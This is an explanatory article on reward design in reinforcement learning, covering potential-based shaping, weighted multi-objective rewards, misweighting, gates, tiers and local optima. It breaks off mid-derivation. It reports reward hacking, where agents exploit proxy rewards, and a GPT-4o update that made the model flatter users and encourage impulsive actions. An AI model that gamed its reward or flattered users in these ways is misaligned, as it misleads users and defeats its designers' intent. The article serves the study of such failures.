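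Mannion and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures. Each move takes a point off the time score, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. In the original version, the nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one move to reach, while the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19. The researchers trained Q-learning agents with 100 different weightings of time and treasure, and repeated the experiment 30 times. One potential led the submarine toward valuable treasures, while a deliberately poor one led it to the upper right corner, far from all of them.

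In a version with adjusted treasure values, the agents found all ten Pareto-optimal policies with the good potential, with the poor one and with no shaping. The good potential sped up learning and the poor one slowed it down. In the original version, the agents ended up with only two of the ten policies in all three conditions, because a weighted sum of time and treasure cannot make the other eight optimal. The good potential led the agents to try more of those eight policies during training, but the agents did not keep them.

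The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping preserves the set of equilibria (combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy), but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

### A test on a running humanoid

Estimates for a small grid can fit in a table, but robot controllers usually use neural networks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two forms of shaping on a simulated humanoid that learned to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. The baseline reward gave up to 10 points per step for matching the speed and up to 5 for matching the turning rate, with penalties for effort, jerky actions and falling. Three shaping terms rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and a regular leg posture.

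Jeon and colleagues trained the robot with the baseline reward alone, with the shaping terms added directly, and with the same terms in potential-based form. Each setup had ten runs of 1,000 policy updates. To keep the comparison fair, they scored all the policies on the baseline reward only.

The three setups reached similar performance. Potential-based shaping led to a slightly higher return slightly sooner, but the gain was marginal. The runs also differed less from one another:

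| Setup | Variance between runs at the end |
|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | 0.946 |
| Direct shaping | 1.905 |
| Baseline only | 2.025 |

Robots trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both forms of shaping corrected this gait.

The potential-based and direct terms differed mainly when Jeon and colleagues changed the weights. They trained the robot with one shaping term at a time, at weights from a tenth to ten times the tuned value. The potential-based terms gave much more consistent results. With large weights, the direct terms made the robot sacrifice running for posture. The term for an upright torso was particularly harmful because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns.

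However, the potential-based terms in this experiment did not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because training was unstable with it. The discounted formula can also penalize an improvement. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the posture score rises from 0.995 to 1, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.995 = −0.005.

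The effect of this change on the return is easy to calculate. With γ = 0.99 in the return but not in the shaping term, the shaping rewards over a long episode add up to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\,[\,\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_3) + \dots\,]$$

The second part is an ordinary bonus on every step, at a hundredth of the weight. The upright-torso term had a weight of 1 in its potential-based form, so it acted like a direct bonus of at most 0.01 per step. The direct version had a weight of 5. At ten times the tuned weights, the bonuses would be 0.1 and 50 per step, compared with at most 15 for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. This probably explains much of the difference in sensitivity.

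### Hints and real goals

Body height in the humanoid experiment shows why a designer should not use potential-based shaping for everything. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct term and 0.639 metres with the potential-based one. The freedom to run taller is an advantage if the 0.60-metre target was only meant to help the robot learn. But if the robot has to fit under a low ceiling, height is a real goal and needs an ordinary reward term.

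A potential-based term for energy use or passenger comfort adds the same total to careful and wasteful policies, so it gives the agent no lasting reason to be careful. When two real goals conflict, the designer still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. If a driving reward ranks a crash above staying parked, potential-based shaping also preserves that ranking.

The theorem also covers only optimal policies. It does not guarantee that a finite training run will find one, and Wiewiora's result implies that a poor potential can start the learner further from an optimal policy.

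Potential-based shaping also doesn't help methods such as GRPO when each attempt's score is its total return, because it adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every score in the group and leaves the advantages unchanged. A group of failed attempts therefore still gives no signal, even if one of them nearly succeeded.

One way around this is to give each step its own credit instead of comparing totals. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, split each solution to a mathematics problem into six segments. They credited each segment with the change in the chance of success, which they estimated by having the model finish the solution several times from each segment boundary. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO. But these extra completions made up 91% of the generated text.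 When both methods generated the same amount of text, the model was 14.3 points less accurate than with ordinary GRPO.

### Ranking failed attempts

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, instead gave up the guarantee so that failed attempts would have different scores. They trained language models on long computer tasks, such as building a clean database from months of messy sales records. A program generates each task from a hidden correct solution, so a scorer can measure how much of the work is complete after every turn. The potential runs from 0 to 1, and a later stage earns no credit if it rests on a wrong earlier one. The total reward for an attempt is

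$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + \lambda\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where the first part is 1 if the agent submits a correct solution and 0 otherwise, Φ(s_T) is the potential of the final state, and λ is 0.25. Potential-based shaping would set Φ(s_T) to zero. Hu and colleagues keep it on purpose.

They checked how much this helps by running eight attempts on each of 12 versions of the database task, with both an untrained and a trained 27-billion-parameter model. None of the 192 attempts passed, so a pass/fail reward alone would have given GRPO nothing to learn from in any of the 24 groups. The final potentials varied within every group, with values from 0.05 to 1. One attempt completed the whole database but never submitted it, so it earned 0.25 instead of 1.25.

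A passing attempt always earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no single failure can outscore a success. But training compares policies by their average reward, and a policy that often comes close can have a higher average than one that passes more often. Suppose policy 1 passes with probability p₁ and policy 2 with a higher probability p₂. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average final potentials of their failed attempts. The expected reward of policy 1 is

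$$E_1 = p_1(1+\lambda) + (1-p_1)\,\lambda\,m_1$$

and the formula for policy 2 is the same with p₂ and m₂. The difference is

$$E_1 - E_2 = (p_1-p_2)(1+\lambda) + \lambda\,[(1-p_1)m_1 - (1-p_2)m_2]$$

The worst case has m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0, where the less successful policy fails just short of the end and the other makes no progress when it fails. The difference is then (p₁ − p₂)(1 + λ) + λ(1 − p₁). It can be positive only if

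$$p_2 - p_1 < \frac{\lambda(1-p_1)}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.2 × (1 − p₁), which is at most 0.2.

For example, suppose policy 1 passes 10% of the time and its failures reach an average potential of 0.90. Policy 2 passes 20% of the time, but its failures reach an average of only 0.05. Their expected rewards are 0.33 and 0.26, so training favors policy 1 even though it succeeds half as often. If policy 2 passed at least 28% of the time, policy 1 could not have the higher expected reward.

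A gap of 0.2 is large for these tasks, since Hu and colleagues put an untrained open model's success rate at roughly 10% or lower. The bound shrinks as the agent improves, to 0.1 when p₁ is 50% and 0.02 when it is 90%. A smaller λ would also reduce the bound, to at most 0.048 at λ = 0.05. In a group where every attempt fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ, so a smaller value would rank the failures equally well. Hu and colleagues used λ = 0.25 throughout and did not tune it.

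Their comparison with a pass-or-fail reward shows no sign of harm, but it is small. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the progress reward had an average score of 0.29 on 18 test tasks, compared with 0.25 for the same model trained on passing alone. The progress-reward model fully solved two tasks in at least one of five attempts, while the other model solved one. The progress reward also reduced the compute for a training step from 16.7 to 9.0 GPU-hours.

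A third version of the reward gave the agent the current potential on every turn instead of the change in potential. The agent's average score was the same, 0.29, but it solved only one task. More of its attempts ran out of space before submitting an answer, as one would expect when an agent earns reward repeatedly for the same progress.

When all the attempts in a group fail, the potential alone determines which ones the update reinforces. Hu and colleagues argue that this is safe in their case because the scorer compares the work with a known correct solution. *World Potential Model* (2026) also keeps the final potential of failed episodes, but its potential comes from a frozen evaluator that draws on pretrained knowledge. If the evaluator overrates a failed attempt, GRPO may reinforce the mistakes in it.

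## What weights can and cannot express when goals conflict

Potential-based shaping cannot settle the trade-off between two conflicting outcomes that a designer wants for their own sake. Most designers instead put a weight on each goal, but for some ordinary preferences, no choice of weights makes the preferred policy optimal.

Suppose a delivery robot gets a score from 0 to 10 for speed and another for the condition of the parcel. The list of a policy's scores before anyone adds them up is its reward profile, so a robot that arrives very fast with a crushed parcel has the profile (10, 0). Policy π′ dominates policy π if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one:

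$$V_i(\pi') \ge V_i(\pi) \text{ for every goal } i, \qquad V_j(\pi') > V_j(\pi) \text{ for some goal } j$$

Here V_i(π) is the expected return of π on goal i. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. A policy that scores (4, 4) dominates one that scores (3, 3), so nobody who wants both speed and care would choose the policy that scores (3, 3). Neither (10, 0) nor (4, 4) dominates the other, so the choice depends on what the designer wants.

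### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the robot has three possible policies: a fast one that scores (10, 0), a balanced one that scores (4, 4) and a careful one that scores (0, 10). All three are Pareto-optimal. If speed has a weight of w and care has a weight of 1 − w, the weighted sums are

$$\text{fast: } 10w \qquad \text{balanced: } 4 \qquad \text{careful: } 10(1-w)$$

One of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5, so the balanced policy never wins.

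| Weight on speed | Fast | Balanced | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The best policy jumps from one extreme to the other at equal weights. With a weight of 0.51 on speed, the robot crushes parcels, while at 0.49 it works very slowly. Finer tuning doesn't help, because no weight will reliably produce a policy between these two. Measuring speed in different units would only move the jump to a different weight.

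If the balanced policy scored (6, 6) instead, it would be the best policy at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph with speed on one axis and care on the other, (6, 6) lies above the straight line between the two extremes, and (4, 4) lies below it. A weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge, known in the literature as the convex hull.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that this is a fundamental limitation of reducing several goals to one number. It is why the submarine agents in Deep Sea Treasure missed most of the Pareto-optimal policies.

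A weighted sum that ranks a compromise below the alternatives is a limitation only if the designer prefers the compromise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mining company that can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. If the company sells everything at market prices, those prices are the correct weights, and it should not dig at the mixed site when another site would earn more. But the owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. That preference has no fixed exchange rate between the minerals, so no set of prices can represent it.

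Even when suitable weights exist, they are hard to choose in advance. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a designer who wants a power station to double its output can't simply double the weight on output, because the outcome may not change in proportion. They also cite two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the two goals, and some of its policies were better than those from the first study.

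Adding up the scores also hides the reasons for a decision. In another of their examples, a robot has smashed a vase, and its single value estimate shows only that swerving would have been worth 3.451 less. Separate estimates could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then judge whether the robot had misjudged that risk or given it too much weight.

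### Averages and single episodes

One objection is that the robot does not need the balanced policy. It could toss a coin before each delivery and follow the fast policy on heads and the careful one on tails. Its average scores would be (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both goals. Roijers and colleagues show that some mixture of the policies that weights can select will match or beat any other policy on average.

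Still, no choice of weights makes a mixture strictly best. At equal weights, the fast policy, the careful policy and every mixture of the two have a return of 5, and at any other weights either the fast or the careful policy is strictly best. To get a mixture, the designer would have to train both policies and add the coin toss afterwards.

The coin toss also fails if every delivery has to be both reasonably fast and reasonably careful. Suppose a delivery is worth only the lower of its two scores. There are then two ways to value a policy, depending on whether the averaging comes first or last:

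$$u(E[\mathbf{R}]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad E[u(\mathbf{R})]$$

**R** is the list of returns from one episode, and u is the rule that turns the list into a single value, here the minimum. Averaging the returns before applying u gives the coin-tossing robot a value of min(5, 5) = 5. Applying u to each delivery before averaging gives it a value of 0, because every delivery has a zero in its list of returns. The balanced policy has a value of 4 either way.

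*AETDICE* (2026) notes that the two calculations agree whenever u is a weighted sum. A weighted sum therefore gives the coin-tossing robot the same return as a robot that scores (5, 5) on every delivery, although half of the first robot's parcels arrive crushed and the other half arrive late.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones and only the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, every journey has to be on time. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) makes the same point about medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own cure and side effects rather than the average over all patients. Roijers and colleagues add that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be unethical in any case.

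Sometimes the agent can serve both goals within one episode by taking turns, though a robot with a single parcel may not have that option. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White (1982), an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) gives returns of (10, 10), while alternating between the other two gives about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating is better on both goals whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

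The designer could pay the agent the lower of its two totals at the end of each episode. That makes the balanced delivery policy optimal, but it breaks an assumption behind most learning algorithms, which is that the agent can choose well from the current state without knowing what it has already earned. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent chooses between a final reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5):

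| Already earned | Lower total after (4, 4) | Lower total after (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| (3, 3) | 7 | 3 |

The best action depends on the rewards the agent has already collected, so the designer has to add the running totals to the state. This gives the agent many more states to learn about.

### Misweighting in theory

A reward can use the wrong weights even when the designer has chosen the right goals and a suitable set of weights exists. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting. The proxy reward used in training includes the same goals as the true reward but weights them differently. The driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked had this fault when they included a collision penalty but set it far too low.

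Misweighting can be harmless up to a point and then change the behaviour completely. Suppose the balanced delivery policy scores (6, 6) and the true weights are equal. Its true value is then 6, and the true value of each extreme policy is 5. Training with a weight of 0.55 on speed still selects the balanced policy. At 0.65, the fast policy scores 6.5, so training selects it and the true value drops to 5.

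A more capable agent can cross that threshold without any change to the weights. If the robot's motors and training allow it to reach only (8, 0) at top speed, the fast policy scores 5.2 at a weight of 0.65, and the balanced policy still scores highest. Once the robot can score more than 9.2 for speed, the fast policy scores highest instead. Switching to it raises the training reward but lowers the true reward.

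Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved how common such disagreements are. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies exists for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. Their main theorem states that two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

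The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions, where each reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. The set of all policies that choose actions at random meets this condition, as do the set of policies that come close to the best proxy score and the set of policies that are almost free of randomness. A designer therefore can't avoid the problem by considering only well-trained agents.

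This is because small adjustments can trade one goal for another at almost any rate. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the proxy weights are 0.6 and 0.4. An adjustment that gains 1 point on the first goal and loses 1.1 on the second raises the proxy reward by 0.16 but lowers the true reward by 0.05. Potential-based shaping passes the test because it preserves the ranking.

If the number of policies is finite, the theorem doesn't apply, and Skalse and colleagues prove that some safe, non-equivalent proxy always exists. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, which gives it eight possible policies. The true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy assigns 1 to each. This proxy never reverses the true order of any two policies. If the kitchen were worth 3, the proxy would wrongly rank cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth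 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

The first version is no longer safe if choices can be random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 from the proxy and has a true value of 2. Always cleaning the attic, and cleaning the bedroom one time in ten, raises the proxy reward to 1.1 but lowers the true value to 1.15.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a pair of policies even if they barely differ or if training would never find them. In their words, hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", so experiments are needed to find out how often bad weights do real damage.

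### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. Four rewards were misweighted, four measured a goal in the wrong way, and one measured a goal in only part of the environment. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one, while varying the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The networks were tiny by current standards, and one reference policy had only four hidden units.

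In the summary table, the true reward drops for five of the nine proxy rewards. Only one of those five is misweighted, a traffic reward that penalises lane changes too little, and it led to a sudden, damaging shift in behaviour as the networks grew. The table lists the other three misweighted rewards as harmless. They put too little weight on acceleration in traffic, on health costs in the COVID task and on smooth movement in Riverraid.

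By contrast, four of the five rewards with the wrong measure or scope did harm. One replaced commuting time with average speed on a highway. Larger networks learned to stop a car on the entry ramp so that the many cars already on the highway did not have to slow down. Average speed rose, but the people on the ramp were stuck. Changing the weight on average speed would not make it measure how long those people waited.

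Other results in the same paper weaken the case that misweighting is usually safe. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the misweighted Riverraid reward, the true reward first rose and then fell. They also labelled individual policies for a separate test of whether software could detect bad behaviour. They labelled 7 of 10 policies trained on one misweighted traffic reward as problematic, and 9 of 12 trained on another, although the summary table marks only one misweighted traffic reward as harmful.

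The labels are not conclusive. One researcher assigned them by comparing each policy's true reward with that of other policies, and left out ambiguous cases, so a "problematic" policy may only be worse than the others. The summary table appears to reflect network size, which would explain why it doesn't show the effect of longer training. The results show signs of harm for three of the four misweighted rewards, with COVID health costs the exception. Four cases with hand-picked weights can't establish how often misweighting causes harm, since weights slightly further off might have changed the result.

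Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and true rewards usually remained positively correlated, even where training on the proxy did harm, so a designer who checks for this correlation could still miss the problem.

### A balance that changed between model updates

A similar problem may have affected OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

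OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the final behaviour. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new reward signal was therefore not the only possible cause of the increased sycophancy.

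According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. A simple calculation shows how that can happen with reward signals. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. With either new signal alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.1. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, although nobody has changed the weight on the main signal. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

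OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on the episode, objects that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, and recommends using them only to assess models. The disagreement is partly about whether the ratings were misweighted or were the wrong measure. If they measure helpfulness but had too much influence, a lower weight would fix the problem. If they measure how pleasant an answer feels, they are the wrong measure, like average speed on the highway, and a lower weight would only reduce the damage.

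### Priority orders

A designer who does not want to set an exchange rate between goals can rank them instead. Under a strict priority order, the agent compares policies on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. This protects the first goal completely, but the second hardly ever matters, because exact ties are rare. If speed comes first, a delivery policy that scores 10 on speed and 0 on care beats one that scores 9.99 on speed and 10 on care. To get the same result from a weighted sum, the designer would have to weight speed more than 1,000 times as heavily as care.

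A threshold makes the order more useful. Suppose the robot must score at least 4 for speed and should then be as careful as possible. The careful policy does not qualify, and the balanced policy beats the fast one, so a threshold can select the (4, 4) policy that no weights could. But the cutoff is abrupt, so a policy that scored (3.9, 10) would lose to the (4, 4) policy despite being much more careful and only slightly slower.

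The threshold must also apply to each delivery. If it applies only to the average, the robot can follow the fast policy 40% of the time and the careful one 60% of the time, for average scores of (4, 6). That meets the requirement and beats the balanced policy on care, but most of the deliveries are as slow as possible. To apply the threshold within each episode, the agent again has to keep track of what it has already earned. (Some training methods enforce limits on averages with a weight that adjusts itself.)

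### Gates

A gate pays for a secondary goal only when the agent has met the main one. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptR1*, used one to make a language model think less while it answered questions that require several searches. Before each search or answer, the model can either write out its reasoning or skip it. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{ans}} + \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{ans}} \ge \tau]\;\omega\, r_{\text{ans}} R_{\text{skip}}$$

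where r_ans scores the answer from 0 to 1, and R_skip rises with the number of skipped steps up to a maximum of 1. The bonus has a weight ω of 0.2, and the gate τ is 0.6. If the designer simply added 0.2 × R_skip to every score, a model that could not answer a question would still earn 0.2 by skipping all its reasoning. With the gate, it earns nothing for that.

In the main experiment, the model wrote 70% less reasoning, and its average answer score rose from 59.3 to 60.7 out of 100. The test had only 768 questions, so this small rise may be due to chance. On four of the six sets of questions, the model skipped its reasoning at least 99% of the time, which suggests that most of this reasoning had not helped.

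The gate wasn't enough without the maximum on R_skip. When Wang and colleagues removed that limit, the average score fell to 56.2. They attribute the drop to the bonus dominating training, as one would expect when an agent can collect a small reward repeatedly.

A gate also allows trade-offs among the answers that pass it. A perfect answer with full reasoning gets a reward of 1, and so does an answer that scores 0.83 with the maximum skipping bonus. The bonus can also offset lower accuracy across many questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions perfectly with full reasoning and scores 0 on the rest, for an average reward of 0.60. If it skips all its reasoning and its accuracy falls to 55%, its average reward rises to 0.55 × 1.2 = 0.66. Skipping all reasoning increases the average reward as long as accuracy stays above 50%.

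Something like this happened late in training on the difficult Musique questions. The answer score peaked above 0.6, then fell to about 0.45 as the model cut its reasoning further. That score is below the break-even point in the calculation, so the incentive can explain only part of the fall. Wang and colleagues list unstable training as a limitation.

The gate adds another number to tune. At a weight of 0.2, the average answer score was 58.4 with a gate of 0.2, 60.7 with a gate of 0.6 and 58.4 with a gate of 0.8. The results for the weight were more erratic:

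| Weight ω on the skipping bonus | Average answer score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.5 |
| 0.2 | 60.7 |
| 0.3 | 55.8 |
| 0.4 | 58.6 |
| 0.5 | 58.0 |
| 0.6 | 55.9 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as an inverted U, but the score drops at 0.3 and recovers at 0.4. Some of the apparent advantage of 0.2 is probably noise.

### Tiers

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, sort the states of a task into levels of desirability and derive the rewards from the order. The simplest case has obstacles, ordinary background states and goals, and an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or an obstacle. The rewards must satisfy

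$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle term, which can be written as B, is the return from wandering through background states forever. An agent that reaches a goal or an obstacle after t steps, with a reward of r on arrival, has a return of

$$B + \gamma^t (r - B)$$

Reaching a goal sooner gives a higher return because r is greater than B for a goal, and reaching an obstacle later does too because r is less than B for an obstacle. A policy that reaches goals sooner and more often than another, and obstacles later and less often, therefore has a higher return. So the policy with the highest return is Pareto-optimal in Zhou and colleagues' sense, which concerns the chances of having reached a goal or an obstacle by each point in time.

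Putting the rewards in the right order does not guarantee a policy that no other policy dominates. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, lava is worth −1, each background step −0.9 and the goal 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Wandering forever is worth −9, so an agent loses fewer points by falling into the lava. The researchers also sampled 1,000 random sets of rewards with lava lowest and the goal highest, and 90.5% of the sets led to policies that another policy dominated.

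The designer doesn't need to know how actions lead to new states for the guarantee to hold, but still has to sort the states into tiers. The guarantee also doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal policy the agent learns. If one policy reaches the goal 5% more often but hits an obstacle 8% more often, either could be optimal, depending on the exact rewards. A designer who cares which one the agent learns has to set those rewards, and so faces the same problem as with weights.

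Adding tiers creates a numerical problem because each tier's penalty must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times the penalty of the tier above it. With six tiers and a discount factor of 0.99, the worst penalty is about 100 million times the smallest one. Neural networks usually train on rewards within a small range, but when Zhou and colleagues scaled them to lie between −1 and 0, the rewards for the better tiers became almost indistinguishable. In one navigation task, going from three tiers to five sped up learning, but using more than five slowed it down. Zhou and colleagues had lowered the discount factor to 0.5 for these experiments to keep the penalties closer together.

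## Why learning can stop at a partial goal

Even when a reward function ranks the intended behaviour highest, the agent still has to find that behaviour. Policy-gradient methods change the policy in small steps, so they can stop at a local optimum, where no small change increases the expected reward. The result can look the same as when the reward function ranks the wrong behaviour highest. A robot might stand still because standing still earns the most reward, or because it never walked well enough to earn more than it did by standing still.

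More exploration or a better algorithm can get an agent out of a local optimum, but if the behavior that maximizes the reward is not the intended one, the designer has to change the reward.

### Scoring the intended behaviour

The designer can tell the two apart by scoring the intended behaviour under the training reward and comparing its return with that of the learned policy:

$$J(\text{intended}) > J(\text{learned}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the search failed}$$

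$$J(\text{intended}) \le J(\text{learned}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reward is at fault}$$

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test. In his example, a learning algorithm trains a helicopter to land with its engine off, but a human pilot still lands more smoothly and safely. If the pilot's flight has the higher return, the reward function ranks the two landings correctly and the algorithm failed to maximize it. Otherwise, the reward function doesn't capture what makes a landing good. The test works even if the pilot isn't optimal, as long as the pilot lands better than the trained controller.

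Ng also suggests running the test on many errors and counting the results. If 95% of a system's errors come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them.

The test compares only two behaviours, so it can miss a wrong optimum that the agent hasn't found yet. With a touch reward of 0.2, for example, the soccer robot earned more by touching the ball endlessly than by scoring. If training produced a robot that stands still and earns 0, the test would indicate a fault in the search, because scoring earns more than that. A better search would then lead the robot to touch the ball endlessly, so the designer has to repeat the test after each repair.

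The discount factor can also change the result. In a student project, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta (2024) trained an agent on the mountain car problem, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car lost 0.95 points on every step and another 0.05 whenever it used its engine, with a limit of 200 steps. The agent learned never to use the engine, and training it five times as long made no difference.

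Gupta calls this a local optimum. Without discounting, that is correct: standing still scores −190, while a car that reaches the top in 120 steps with its engine always on scores −120. (When Gupta later added a reward for speed, the trained cars took between 111 and 178 steps on average.) But the agent trained with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives

$$\text{standing still: } -0.95 \times \frac{1-0.9^{200}}{1-0.9} = -9.5 \qquad \text{climbing: } -\frac{1-0.9^{120}}{1-0.9} = -10.0$$

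Standing still was the better policy under the return the agent was maximising, so the optimum itself was wrong. Climbing in 120 steps gives a higher return only when the discount factor is above about 0.98.

### Traps, plateaus and lost practice

When the search is at fault, the policy may be at a strict local maximum, where every small change lowers the return, or on a plateau, where some small changes raise the return, but by so little that learning seems to have stopped. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) defines a plateau as a nearly flat point on the learning curve where progress has slowed and is about to speed up again. Longer training gets past a plateau but not past a strict local maximum.

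A plateau can be extremely flat. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent moves along a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, only one of the four actions is correct. If the policy chooses it less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient in a long chain is at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600, that is less than 10⁻⁷¹, even though the policy is far from optimal.

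Learning can also stall through a feedback loop, because the agent trains on the attempts its own policy produces. If early attempts at a skill score badly, the agent makes fewer of them, so it gets less of the practice that would have raised their score.

### A distance reward on a curved track

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration of a strict local maximum. An agent moves along a curved track for five steps. It earns 1 if it ends at the goal, and otherwise is penalized by its straight-line distance from the goal. Because the track bends, the agent has to move away from the goal before reaching it. Instead, it learns to stop at a point that is closer to the goal than the stretches of track on either side. The reward favors reaching the goal, which earns 1, over stopping at that point, which earns less than 0, so the failure comes from the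 search.

Trott and colleagues got the agent out by running two attempts from the same start toward the same goal. Each attempt then earns reward for ending far from where the other one ended. For an attempt that ends at s and misses the goal g, the reward is

$$r' = \min\,[\,0,\; -d(s,g) + d(s,\bar{s})\,]$$

where d is distance and s̄ is the end point of the other attempt. Suppose the trap is 3 metres from the goal, and another point on the track is 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the trap. Under the plain distance reward, the trap scores −3 and the other point −5. If the other attempt ended in the trap, however, ending there as well still scores −3, while the farther point scores −5 + 4 = −1.

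The update usually leaves out the attempt that ended closer to the goal, because reinforcing it would lead the agent back to the local optimum. It includes that attempt if it reached the goal or if the two attempts ended near each other. Once the agent reaches the goal reliably, it receives only the reward for success.

Trott and colleagues tested this in two mazes, with five runs per method in each. The agent never reached the goal with the distance reward alone, but reached it in every run with paired attempts. Another method, which learns from failed attempts by treating their end points as the goal, succeeded in one run in the first maze and three in the second.

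The researchers also found the feedback loop in a task that required no detour. The agent moved around a blank 13 × 13 grid and switched pixels on or off to match a pattern, with a reward based on the number of wrong pixels. If the pattern has 20 pixels, switching on a random pixel is correct only 12% of the time and adds 0.76 wrong pixels on average. The agent quickly learned not to switch any pixels, so it never learned which ones to switch. In a similar task in the video game Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Paired attempts solved both problems.

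The method works only if the designer can repeat an episode with the same goal. In long U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the route is farther from the goal than the trap is, success also depended on carefully choosing how close together the two attempts had to end for the update to include both.

### A shortcut that ends practice

The same loop can occur when every reward term measures something useful. Suppose a language model is trained to solve math problems with a reward that gives up to 1 point each for a correct answer, the required format and a length within the limit. The model can write a short, well-formatted guess or try to work out the answer. At first, its attempts to work out the answer are usually wrong and often break the format or run too long.

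| Behaviour | Correct | Format | Length | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Honest attempt now | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Honest attempt after practice | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The practised behaviour scores 0.8 more than the guess, so the reward ranks the two correctly. But if p is the share of honest attempts and h is their current average score, the expected return is ph + 2(1 − p). With a single parameter for the log-odds of an honest attempt, the gradient is

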